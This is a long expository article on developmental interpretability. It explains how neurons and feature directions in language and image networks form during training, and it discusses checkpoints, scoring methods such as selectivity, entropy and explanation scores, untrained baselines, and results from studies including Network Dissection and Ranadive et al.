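# Developmental Interpretability: How Interpretable Directions Form During Training and Which Data Causes Them

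## Neurons, directions and saved stages of training

Developmental interpretability studies how the internal structure of a neural network forms during training. It is a branch of interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside these networks. Most interpretability researchers examine a network after training has ended, but developmental researchers also examine copies saved during training. Much of their work concerns language models, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some concerns networks that classify images.

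### Activations, neurons and the residual stream

A neural network calculates an output from an input through a series of layers, using adjustable numbers called weights. The intermediate results are called activations. After training, the weights stay fixed while the activations change with the input. A neuron is one unit of this calculation. It computes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero), and outputs one activation.

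Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the rest of the calculation as reading from and adding to this running vector, which researchers call the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The attention part consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) part works on each position separately, and people usually mean its hidden units when they talk about a transformer's neurons. Each part adds one update to the running vector, so the vector after ten layers is the starting vector plus twenty updates.

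### One meaning, several meanings

Interpreting a model would be simplest if each neuron stood for something. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If manually raising or lowering that activation also moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, we can reasonably call it a neuron for blue. A neuron that responds to only one nameable thing is called monosemantic.

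Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In a small language model of their own, they found a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neuroscientists long treated the single neuron as the basic unit of the nervous system, but they have found neurons with mixed responses in brains too, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Researchers still disagree about how many neurons in a language model can be interpreted individually.

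If single neurons are poor units of analysis, combinations of them may be better. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of neurons' activations. For example, if two neurons have activations of 3 and 1 on some word, the strength of their activations along the direction (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1, or 2.6. A single neuron is a special case, since the direction (1, 0) counts only the first neuron. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually assume that each feature lies along some direction.

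Neurons are a reasonable place to look first in an MLP because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which sets them apart from other directions. The residual stream has no such step. Barez and colleagues explain that one could rotate its axes without changing the computation, so there is no reason to expect a meaning to line up with any one axis.

Superposition is the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose that two neurons have to carry three features: German text, plural nouns and dates. Suppose too that activations may be negative. Two neurons span a plane, and the three directions can spread evenly around it, 120 degrees apart:

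| Feature | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| German text | 1 | 0 |
| Plural nouns | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Dates | −0.5 | −0.87 |

When only German text is present, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the reading along each of the others is −0.5, so a rule that ignores negative readings correctly detects only German. If the German text also contains a plural noun, the two directions add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for German and plural nouns are both 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well as long as the features seldom occur together, but the readings become somewhat less accurate when they do. The second neuron is also still polysemantic, since plural nouns raise its activation and dates lower it.

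That makes superposition a natural explanation of polysemantic neurons, but not the only possible one. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one unit could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

To find directions that nobody has named in advance, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It learns to rewrite each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Training penalises it for inaccurate reconstructions and for using too many directions at once. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion sets of activations, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions, and looked most closely at one with 4,096. These directions,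 or features, were on the whole easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers left open whether the network is in any deep sense composed of such features or whether they are a convenient description made afterwards. The same doubt applies to any claim that a feature "formed" at a certain moment.

### Training, checkpoints and the induction head

Training starts from random weights. A language model receives a batch of text and predicts each next token, and a formula turns its errors into one number, the loss. For each weight, calculus then shows whether a small increase or decrease would lower the loss on that batch. The training program adjusts all the weights slightly in this way and goes on to the next batch. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent. Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), an interview with the researcher Naomi Saphra, puts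 the number of tiny tweaks in the trillions. The blue neuron, the German direction and any other structure in the trained network build up through these changes, without anyone writing them in.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one step of training. It is a working network, though it may perform poorly, so a researcher can run text through it and record its activations just as with the finished model. Some developers publish their checkpoints. The Pythia suite of language models includes checkpoints from throughout training, and its training text, a collection called the Pile, is also public.

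A neuron is easy to find again in a later checkpoint because it keeps its place in the network, even if its meaning changes. But Barez and colleagues note that a direction found at one checkpoint has no automatic counterpart at another, because the network may have rearranged its representations in between. One solution is the crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder with a dictionary shared across checkpoints.

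The induction head shows what following a structure through training can reveal. It is an attention head that continues repeated sequences. Consider this text, treating each word as one token:

> Captain Ivarsson lowered the sail. The crew cheered Captain

When a text contains "Captain Ivarsson" and later repeats "Captain", the likely next word is "Ivarsson". Two attention heads in different layers can work together to predict it. At "Ivarsson", the earlier head adds to the residual stream the information that the previous word was "Captain". At the second "Captain", the later head, called the induction head, matches the current word against that stored information, picks out the position of "Ivarsson", and raises the probability of that word. The mechanism does not rely on information about the name, so it works for any A followed by B when A appears again.

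In 2022, Olsson and colleagues tracked induction heads across training checkpoints. According to Barez and colleagues, seeing a sequence once did not help the models predict its repetition at early checkpoints. The heads then formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the models became much better at using earlier text to predict later text, which is called in-context learning. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump.

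### Three questions that a finished network leaves open

For any neuron or direction with a clear meaning, one can ask when the meaning appeared, what happened to it afterwards (whether it sharpened, drifted, faded or was replaced by another), and which training data produced it.

Examining the finished network establishes a good deal about how it works. In the Quanta interview, Saphra imagines finding that neuron number 3,000,004 is active when a model is about to produce French, and that raising its activation produces more French. These findings would not explain why the model came to work that way. The final weights are the starting weights plus the sum of all the changes made during training, and we can't recover the individual changes or their order from that sum. A French neuron that appeared in the first hour of training could look the same at the end as one that appeared in the last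 hour.

A network's training history can also change how a finding should be interpreted. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from networks that classify images, in which some neurons respond very strongly to one class, such as cats. Leavitt and Morcos showed that these selective neurons can harm performance, even though their strong responses might suggest that the network needs them. Ranadive and colleagues later found that the neurons were left over from early training, which researchers could not have learned from the neurons' responses in the finished network.

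Ablating an induction head (switching it off) at the end of training can show that the model relies on it then, but not that in-context learning arose because induction heads formed. To test that, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that information about the previous word was available within a single layer, which let induction heads form without a separate earlier head. One-layer models, which otherwise never acquire this in-context learning, now did so, and in deeper models the improvement came earlier. This is much better evidence than the coincidence in timing, and it required new training runs.

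It is also hard to tell which data causes a direction, because the order of the examples matters. Biderman and colleagues point out that data used later in training has more influence on the result. They also warn that people confuse the effect an example would have if the data were reshuffled and the model retrained with the effect it had on a particular model in a particular run. Neither effect can be determined from the weights alone, which don't record what data the network was trained on or in what order.

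Checkpoints do not fully solve these problems. Saphra argued for studying them in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), but wrote that causal claims still need interventions and that some simple claims, such as that a neuron is active when a certain property is present, need no training history. Small chance events early in training can also make two runs develop differently, so a neuron's history in one run may be specific to that run.

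### Two uses of the name

People use "developmental interpretability" in a broad sense and a narrow one. The broad sense covers any study of how internal structure forms, whatever the tools. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it for work on how mechanisms form, evolve and stabilise during training. The idea is older than the name. In a 2021 doctoral thesis, *Training dynamics of neural language models*, Saphra took developmental linguistics as a model for studying networks. In 2022, Teehan and colleagues noted in the survey *Emergent Structures and Training Dynamics in Large Language Models* how little research there was on the emergence of groups of units with related functions.

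The narrow sense dates from July 2023, when Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), including the University of Melbourne mathematician Daniel Murfet, announced a research programme under that name in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*. They acknowledged Saphra's earlier proposal, and Jesse Hoogland wrote in the comments on the post that theirs differed mainly in emphasising phase transitions, meaning sudden changes from one kind of internal structure to another. Their tools come from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The programme treats the loss as a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights and the height is the loss at that setting. It studies the shape of the landscape around the network's current weights, mainly through a measure called the local learning coefficient, and treats changes in the shape as signs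 of new structure.

The founders called this a working hypothesis and listed ways it could fail. The one most relevant to neurons and directions is that phase transitions might be too rare. Large structures such as induction heads might form suddenly while almost everything else grows gradually. In that case, researchers could learn little from the geometry of the loss about when an ordinary feature formed.

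The two senses overlap. Timaeus, the research organisation where Hoogland works, describes a broad aim of understanding how training data gives rise to a model's behaviour, but says it uses singular learning theory to do so. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), which comes from outside the programme, treats developmental interpretability and singular learning theory as a single approach. Barez and colleagues also associate the name with Hoogland's programme, though they include the general study of checkpoints among its methods. They use a separate label, "Interpretability Across Time", for work that aims to predict and steer what a model will learn.

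## Choosing checkpoints, a score and an untrained baseline

To follow a neuron or direction through training, researchers must choose which checkpoints to load, what text to run through them and what to compute from the activations. These choices limit what the study can find. The study also needs an untrained baseline, because a score that is high in a trained network may be almost as high in one with random weights.

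### Checkpoints and their spacing

Few researchers can train large models themselves, so most depend on the checkpoints that developers publish. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints for each model: the random starting weights (step 0), steps 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and then every 1,000th step up to 143,000. Each step uses about 2 million tokens of text, so the later checkpoints are about 2 billion tokens apart.

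The Allen Institute for AI trains its OLMo models for much longer than Pythia. The first OLMo with 7 billion parameters trained on about 2.5 trillion tokens, compared with 300 billion for Pythia. The institute released more than 500 checkpoints of it, one every 1,000 steps, or roughly every 4 billion tokens. These record late training better than Pythia's checkpoints do, but they record the beginning in less detail. With OLMo 3, in November 2025, the institute also published checkpoints from the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant. For PolyPythias, also from 2025, the developers retrained five small Pythia models from nine new random starting points each, so researchers can check whether something they saw in one run happens in the others.

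Early checkpoints need to be close together because networks change fastest near the start. Suppose we can save 18 checkpoints of a run as long as Pythia's. If we space them evenly, the first comes at about step 8,000, after the model has processed about 17 billion tokens. If we instead save at step 1 and at every doubling up to step 131,072, the 18 checkpoints still cover almost the whole run, and 13 of them come before step 8,000.

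Even Pythia's checkpoints are sparse in places. The window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form would run from about step 1,200 to step 2,400 in a Pythia model, and the only checkpoint in that window is at step 2,000. A researcher could use it to confirm that the heads formed around then, but not to tell which of the two cooperating heads formed first. Image networks also change early. In *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023) found that one measure of neurons' meaning rose sharply during the first pass through the training images and, in most layers, fell back over the next few passes.

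Every checkpoint has to be run on the same text. If a neuron responds only to German, and German makes up a tenth of the sample at one checkpoint but a twentieth at the next, the neuron's average activation halves even though the neuron hasn't changed. Using the same text also lets us compare activations token by token. The sample has to be large too, because a neuron that responds to a rare subject may never be active in a small one.

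If we run only the passages that most strongly activate a neuron in the finished model through earlier checkpoints, we save effort and can see how the neuron's final meaning developed. But we miss any earlier meaning that the neuron later lost, because the passages that expressed it would not be in the sample.

### Scoring selectivity for a class

Images in a classification dataset come with labels, so a simple score can compare a neuron's responses across them. The class selectivity index, which Ranadive and colleagues took from earlier work by Leavitt and Morcos, is

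> SI = (m_max − m_rest) / (m_max + m_rest)

Here m_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and m_rest is its average activation on all other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron with the same average for every class and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. Ranadive and colleagues computed it for ResNet-50, an image network, trained on the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. Their neurons are filters that the network applies at every position in the image, and they averaged each filter's activation over the positions. They also added a tiny constant to the index's denominator to avoid dividing by zero when a neuron is never active.

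| Neuron | m_max | m_rest | SI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers one class | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hardly distinguishes the classes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.09 |
| Responds equally to cats and cars, and to none of the other 998 classes | 1 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

The last row shows a problem with using the index to measure monosemanticity. The neuron is polysemantic, but its index is almost perfect because its response to cars is averaged with 998 zeros. The index can also be too low. A neuron that detects curves has a clear meaning, but its index will be close to 0 because curves appear in pictures of nearly everything.

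Two more properties of the index matter when comparing checkpoints. It ignores scale, so averages of 0.009 and 0.003 also give 0.5, and a neuron can score well while barely contributing to the network. It is also designed for activations that are never negative. That was true of Ranadive and colleagues' network, but many language models use activation functions that allow negative values. With averages of 0.3 and −0.2, the formula gives 5, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

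### Scoring spread over tokens and meanings

Ordinary text has no class labels, but it does have tokens. Token entropy measures how widely a neuron's response is spread over the vocabulary. For each token d, let p_d be the share of the neuron's total response that falls on that token. The entropy is then

> H = −Σ p_d ln p_d

where the sum runs over the vocabulary and the unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. A response that is spread evenly over four tokens has an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. If 90% of it falls on one of the four and the rest is spread evenly over the other three, the entropy is 0.43. A convenient way to read the number is to raise e to its power, which gives the number of equally favoured tokens that would produce the same entropy: 4 in the first case and about 1.5 in the second.

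*TopK Language Models* (Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues, 2025) used this score to compare ordinary language models with models in which most layers keep only their 64 largest activations. The vocabulary had 32,000 tokens, so the maximum score was 10.4 nats. In the earliest layers of an ordinary model, the average was about 9.3 to 9.5, equivalent to an even spread over 11,000 to 13,000 tokens. In the restricted layers of the modified models, it was about 6 to 7, equivalent to an even spread over 400 to 1,100 tokens. The "neurons" here are coordinates of the residual stream, so we can infer little from the high figures about the neurons in an ordinary model's MLPs.

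The way the response to each token is averaged can change the entropy a lot. Takahashi and colleagues describe the quantity behind p_d as the neuron's average response to a token, but their formula divides the summed response by the length of the whole corpus, not by the number of times the token occurs. Common tokens therefore count for more. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 0.1 on each of 1,000 occurrences of "the" and of 10 on each of 10 occurrences of "Ivarsson". The totals are equal, so the formula assigns half of the response to each word and the entropy is 0.69 nats. If we average over occurrences instead, "Ivarsson" receives 99% of the response and the entropy is 0.06 nats. Either version is defensible, but a study has to use the same one at every checkpoint.

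A neuron can also have low token entropy without having a clear meaning. One that responds only to "cat" and "carburettor" has an entropy of at most 0.69, while one that responds to every word of a German sentence may have 7 or more. If a neuron changes from detecting one word to detecting a subject, its token entropy will rise, and someone who uses entropy to measure clarity will wrongly conclude that the neuron became less clear.

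Semantic entropy is an attempt to account for relatedness. Takahashi and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Find the tokens to which the neuron responds strongly on average. Their threshold is 70% of the 99.9th percentile of the average activations.
2. Take the vector that represents each of these tokens and compute the cosine similarity of every pair. This is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.
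3. Sort the pairs into 1,000 bins by similarity, weighting each pair by the product of the two tokens' frequencies.
4. Compute the entropy of the resulting histogram, −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of the weight in bin i. The unit is now the bit, and the maximum is about 10.

The ordinary models averaged 4.3 to 4.4 bits of entropy and the modified ones 3.0 to 3.7. Takahashi and colleagues interpret a low value as a sign that the favoured tokens belong together. But the formula measures whether the similarities are alike, not whether they are high, so unrelated tokens can also score low. For example, if there are three equally common tokens and each token's comparison with itself is left out, the entropy is 0 whenever every pair has the same similarity, because all the weight is in one bin. This holds for "work", "job" and "labour" with a similarity of 0.7 for every pair, and for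 "work", "purple" and "Tuesday" with a similarity of 0.05. Reporting the average similarity next to the entropy would separate the two cases.

The vectors that represent tokens are weights of the model, so they change from checkpoint to checkpoint. If a researcher uses each checkpoint's own vectors, semantic entropy can fall because the model has learned that "work" and "job" are related, even if the neuron has not changed. Using one fixed set of vectors for all checkpoints avoids this.

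### Scoring a written explanation

Unlike the scores so far, automated explanation scores use a written description of what a neuron responds to. A language model reads passages in which the neuron is active and writes a short description, such as "mentions of Colorado". A model then uses only that description to predict when the neuron will be active, and the score measures how accurate the predictions are.

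*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) summarises several ways to set up the prediction. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI introduced simulation in 2023. In simulation, the model predicts an activation for every token, and the score is based on the correlation between predicted and real values. This takes a lot of compute. Paulo and colleagues proposed two tests that take less. In detection, the model picks out the passages that contain activating tokens. In fuzzing, it is given passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the neuron.

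Researchers often report detection and fuzzing results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that the judging model ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, if the judging model gives two correct examples confidences of 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones 0.7 and 0.2, it ranks three of the four pairs of one correct and one incorrect example correctly, so the AUROC is 0.75.

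Some of the best recent results come from *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), in which AI agents ran experiments on neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, and wrote descriptions of them. Given a description, a judging model could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a second test, the researchers switched neurons off and replaced their activations with simulated ones. In the range where the neurons were strongly active, the simulation repaired 73% of the repairable damage. This test is more demanding because it requires the right activation on the right token and measures the effect on the model.

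An explanation score depends on the explaining model and the judging model as well as on the neuron. A neuron can score badly because its behaviour is hard to put into words or because the explaining model missed something. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that weak tools made the late layers of the image network Inception v1 look more incoherent than they were. To compare checkpoints, researchers therefore need to keep both models and their instructions fixed and generate a new explanation at each checkpoint. Reusing the final checkpoint's explanation instead measures how early the neuron's final meaning was in place.

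### What a neuron writes

All the scores above are based on when a neuron is active and leave out its effect on the model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) explains that an MLP neuron in a transformer adds a fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. That vector determines which later predictions become more or less likely.

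A neuron can look very different depending on whether it is judged by the contexts that activate it or by its effect on the model's output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026) describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both when the answer is John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is the author of the fourth Gospel. The contexts that activate the neuron are a mixture of computer security and scripture, and the automated description of its activations doesn't mention "John", even though promoting that word is its one simple effect on the output. The neuron promotes "John" through negative activations, which add its fixed vector in reverse, so a score that discards negative values would miss this useful behaviour entirely.

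*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) classifies neurons by their input and output sides together. It points out that earlier studies often looked at only one side, either the activating contexts or the output weights. One of its measures is the cosine similarity between the direction a neuron reads from the residual stream and the direction it writes back. An active neuron can strengthen what it has detected when this similarity is positive, and weaken it when the similarity is negative. Across 12 models, the typical value was positive in the early layers and negative in the last ones.

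This measure needs only the weights, so it takes little compute at each checkpoint and doesn't depend on any choice of text. It would also detect if a neuron's output vector changed direction between two checkpoints while the neuron still responded to exactly the same words, whereas the neuron's selectivity, entropies and explanation score would all stay the same.

### Why an untrained network is the baseline

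Suppose 70% of the features in a finished model receive good explanations. Before attributing this to training, we need the figure for the same architecture with random weights, because part of any score comes from the data and from how the score is calculated. For example, the class selectivity index uses the largest of many class averages, and with finite samples the largest will be above the others by chance even if the neuron's activation doesn't depend on class.

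Heap and colleagues carried out this check for sparse autoencoders. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and trained autoencoders on the residual stream at several layers of each, with 100 million tokens of text. Each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the residual stream has coordinates, and the autoencoder could use 32 of them at a time. They did this for five versions of each model:

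- the trained model;
- the model at step 0, before any training;
- a model with all its weights replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained weights in each matrix;
- the same, but keeping the trained vectors for the tokens (the embeddings) and the trained output matrix;
- a control, in which the model is the trained one but every occurrence of every token gets a fresh random vector as its input.

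They sampled 100 features at random from each autoencoder. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the explanations and made the predictions, and they mainly used fuzzing as the test.

In the largest model, the fuzzing curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control was near chance. On the usual measures of how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations, the random models were also generally closer to the trained one than to the control. The gap between trained and random was wider in small models, such as the one with 70 million parameters. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose explanation scores separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

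The control suggests that explanations work for random models because each word has a consistent input vector. In a random network, the word "dog" still enters as the same vector every time, and the random layers leave that vector recognizable. An autoencoder can therefore find a direction for "dog", and "the word dog" is an excellent explanation of it. When the input vectors are no longer consistent, the explanations stop working, even though the weights are fully trained.

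Token entropy supports this reading. In the trained models, the features' entropy rose from layer to layer, as we would expect if later layers deal with more abstract properties. In the random models it was generally lower and didn't rise this way, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. Training changed the kind of feature, but the average explanation score counted a feature for the word "dog" the same as one that took the model billions of tokens to learn.

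Heap and colleagues offer two explanations for why random networks contain such tidy directions. One is that the input already has features in superposition and random layers preserve them. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few feature directions, x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions and z holds their mostly small strengths. Multiplying by a single weight matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but not the strengths. The other explanation is that random networks increase this structure or even create it. When Heap and colleagues compressed three sparse features into two dimensions and passed them through a small random network with a nonlinear function, the points separated into arms more clearly than before. Autoencoders also found a fairly sparse description of a random network's output even when the input was Gaussian noise. Heap and colleagues found some support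 for both explanations and left open which matters more in transformers.

The untrained baseline's score also depends on the data. Karvonen and colleagues found that, in models trained on chess games, autoencoders were considerably better at extracting meaningful structure from trained weights than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is unusual because a rare concept often comes with a rare word, whereas a chess concept such as a knight fork need not come with a rare token.

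These results make an average explanation score a poor way to tell when meaningful features form, because in a large model the score could be high at step 0 and stay high while the features changed completely. (Crosscoder studies have also found some features already present at initialisation.) A measure that separates single-token features from abstract ones is more useful, and so is comparing each feature with its own earlier versions. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that features in trained models are an artefact, and their results don't show it.

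The choice of random network also affects the comparison. Step 0 is the natural baseline for a study of checkpoints because the run began there, but Heap and colleagues found that it resembled the trained model less than the re-randomised versions did. They suspect this is because training changes the overall size of the weights, and their re-randomisation preserved the trained size. A difference between step 0 and the final model could therefore be partly due to weight scale, and running both baselines would show how much.

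### From colour to object labels

An experiment on an image network shows more directly how a total can hide a change of kind. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure of interpretability that doesn't need human judges, on whom an earlier study had spent $12,000. The index is the average similarity between the five images that most strongly activate a neuron or direction. The paper also automates a test from the human studies. The computer is given nine images that strongly activate a neuron and guesses which of two further images also does, by picking the one more similar to the nine.

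The result depends on what "similar" means, and they used three definitions. Two images count as similar if their average colours are similar, if they are close according to a network trained to compare images, or if they have the same label in the dataset. In the early layers of the network, the second definition agreed moderately well with human choices, with an AUROC of up to 0.71.

They applied the test to the 256 neurons in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, and to directions found by grouping similar activations. The directions were easier to predict than the neurons. They had the same advantage in an untrained copy of the network, so training did not cause it. Training did change the basis of the predictions. Colour was the best guide to what activated the untrained network's neurons and directions, and in the trained network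 labels became a better guide.

Comparing a trained network with its untrained copy can't show when the shift happened or whether it was gradual. The design would extend easily to checkpoints. One would plot the accuracy for colour and for labels at each checkpoint and look for where the two curves cross.

### How the text changes the answer

Even with a fair baseline, researchers must choose which text to use, because the same neuron in the same model can appear to represent different things in different datasets. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* while looking for meaningful neurons in BERT, an early transformer from Google. Among questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 of the final layer asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset,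 they were about historical events and began with a date. Among sentences from novels, they described people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

To see how general this was, they collected 624,712 sentences from four sources (the three above and a random sample of Wikipedia) and recorded a vector of 768 numbers for each. They then made sets of ten sentences, which were either the top ten for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction, or ten random sentences. Two annotators judged whether each set had a pattern, without knowing whether its sentences were top-activating or random. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and in 14% of the sets of random sentences. So the patterns were real, but each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources.

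Random directions did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their sets. Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this by the layout of BERT's vectors. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to be neighbours and have something in common. Each source also occupies its own region, so the Quora sentences furthest out in a direction lie in a different neighbourhood from the novels' furthest sentences.

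They distinguish two kinds of concept. Some grow more common along a direction from any starting point, while others do so only within one dataset. As evidence, they counted how often a word's frequency steadily rose or fell along a neuron's direction. This happened for 27% of word-neuron pairs in the novels and 23% in the question-answering passages, but for only 7.4% in both datasets.

The "neurons" in this study are coordinates of a layer's output vector, not hidden units of an MLP, so the result is weaker evidence about MLP neurons than its many citations might suggest. Researchers can still make the same error whenever they name a unit from its top examples in a single corpus. In a study of training, they could easily mistake the error for a real change in the unit. If someone had tested an early BERT checkpoint on Quora and a later one on novels, neuron 221 would have seemed to change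 from responding to songs to responding to briefcases.

In November 2026, testingthewaters (2026) also took up this question in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a LessWrong response to the work by Cammarata and by Tigges and colleagues. testingthewaters accepts that the results are interesting but argues that their importance depends on the prompts and documents behind them. One aim of interpretability is to anticipate problems in situations that nobody has tried yet, and explanations that work well on familiar text may not help with that. testingthewaters proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would, and lists five kinds of text to try: patterns that the model has to pick up within the prompt, gibberish, the rare tokens that make models behave strangely, texts that developers emphasize in training (such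 as system prompts), and attempts to get round a model's safeguards.

The post contains no experiment, so it doesn't show that neuron descriptions fail on any of these, but its point applies to the 95% figure. Telling a passage about Colorado from random text is easy, so a description could pass that test without being precise enough to separate Colorado from Utah. Passages that nearly fit the description would make a harder test. They would also be more useful for comparing checkpoints, because a neuron that narrows from western states to Colorado during training may look the same against random text throughout.

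## What happens to single neurons during training

A neuron keeps its place in the network throughout training, so the simplest way to study its history is to compute the same score for it at every checkpoint. Researchers first did this with image networks and later with language models. Some neurons keep a clear meaning from early training to the end, but many lose theirs. A network can also keep performing the same task while the neurons it relies on change.

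### Concept detectors in an image network

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) scored neurons against a collection of images with labels for objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each neuron, they marked the image regions where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then measured the overlap between these regions and a concept's labelled regions, and divided it by the total area covered by either. If this ratio exceeded 0.04 for any concept, they counted the neuron as a detector of the concept with the highest ratio. This threshold is low, since an overlap of 8 pixels is enough if the marked region and a lamp each cover 100 pixels. Other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked.

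They applied the method to copies of AlexNet, an early image network, saved while they trained it on 2.4 million photographs of scenes such as kitchens and coasts. In the last convolutional layer, neurons that detect objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through the data. Bau and colleagues found no sign that these neurons first detected textures or materials and later objects. But their curves show only totals for the layer, so they would not reveal whether a neuron switched from detecting lamps to detecting beds.

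Following single neurons makes most sense if they are more interpretable than other directions. To test this, Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the axes of the same layer's 256 neurons, so that each new axis mixed all the old ones. The rotated layer holds the same information, and a network that undoes the rotation afterwards classifies images exactly as before. But the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, and smaller rotations caused smaller falls. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, draws the same conclusion. In BERT, however, Bolukbasi and colleagues found that random directions were as interpretable as the coordinates of a layer's output. One likely reason for the difference is that AlexNet applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately.

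The training data affected which detectors formed. Networks trained on scenes had more distinct detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's photographs of objects, perhaps because a scene contains several objects that help identify it. A network that learned to colour black-and-white images developed almost no colour detectors. Networks with different random starting weights developed similar numbers of detectors. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activations during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors, even though accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that the rescaling makes it easier for a network to rotate its axes as it trains.

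### Selectivity that rises and recedes

A neuron can have a clear meaning without being necessary for the network's performance. Ranadive and colleagues review ablation studies that found this for neurons selective for one class of image. Morcos and colleagues showed in 2018 that removing such neurons did little harm to a trained network's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues found in the same year that removing them could lower accuracy on some classes while raising it on others, leaving overall accuracy unchanged. In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the loss that penalises selectivity, and networks could still learn well with much less selectivity. But the ablations were all on finished networks, and the penalty mostly applied throughout training, so these studies could not show whether selectivity matters at a particular stage of training.

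Ranadive and colleagues trained ten copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images, and computed the class selectivity index after every epoch. The network has four successive groups of layers, which they call modules 4 to 7. Average selectivity rose sharply in all four during the first epoch. The rise appears in checkpoints saved after 2,000 batches of 128 images, about a fifth of the data. Selectivity then fell quickly over three to five epochs and slowly levelled off in modules 4, 5 and 6, but stayed high in module 7. The final averages were about 0.2 to 0.3 in modules 4 and 5, 0.4 in module 6 and 0.7 in module 7.

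The averages are consistent with the conclusion that selective neurons in a finished network are left over from early training, but they don't show that the neurons selective at the end are the same ones that were selective in the first epoch.

They tested whether the network used these neurons by removing more and more of them from one module at a time, starting with the most selective, and recording how fast accuracy fell. They repeated this at each epoch and also removed neurons in random order as a control. In modules 4 and 6, removing selective neurons did more damage in the early epochs than later, and the pattern was less clear in module 5. Random removal did about the same damage throughout training. It also did more damage than selective removal at every epoch in all three modules, so the selective neurons were less important than average even at their peak. Removing selective neurons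 did more damage than removing random ones only in module 7.

The suppression experiments are better evidence that early selectivity matters. Ranadive and colleagues trained networks with the penalty from Leavitt and Morcos on modules 4 to 6:

> loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

Setting α = −20 penalizes the network for being selective. Applying the penalty from the start of training prevented the early rise in selectivity and clearly reduced accuracy. Starting it at any epoch from 1 to 5 had almost no effect on accuracy, so whatever the penalty disrupts must happen in the first epoch.

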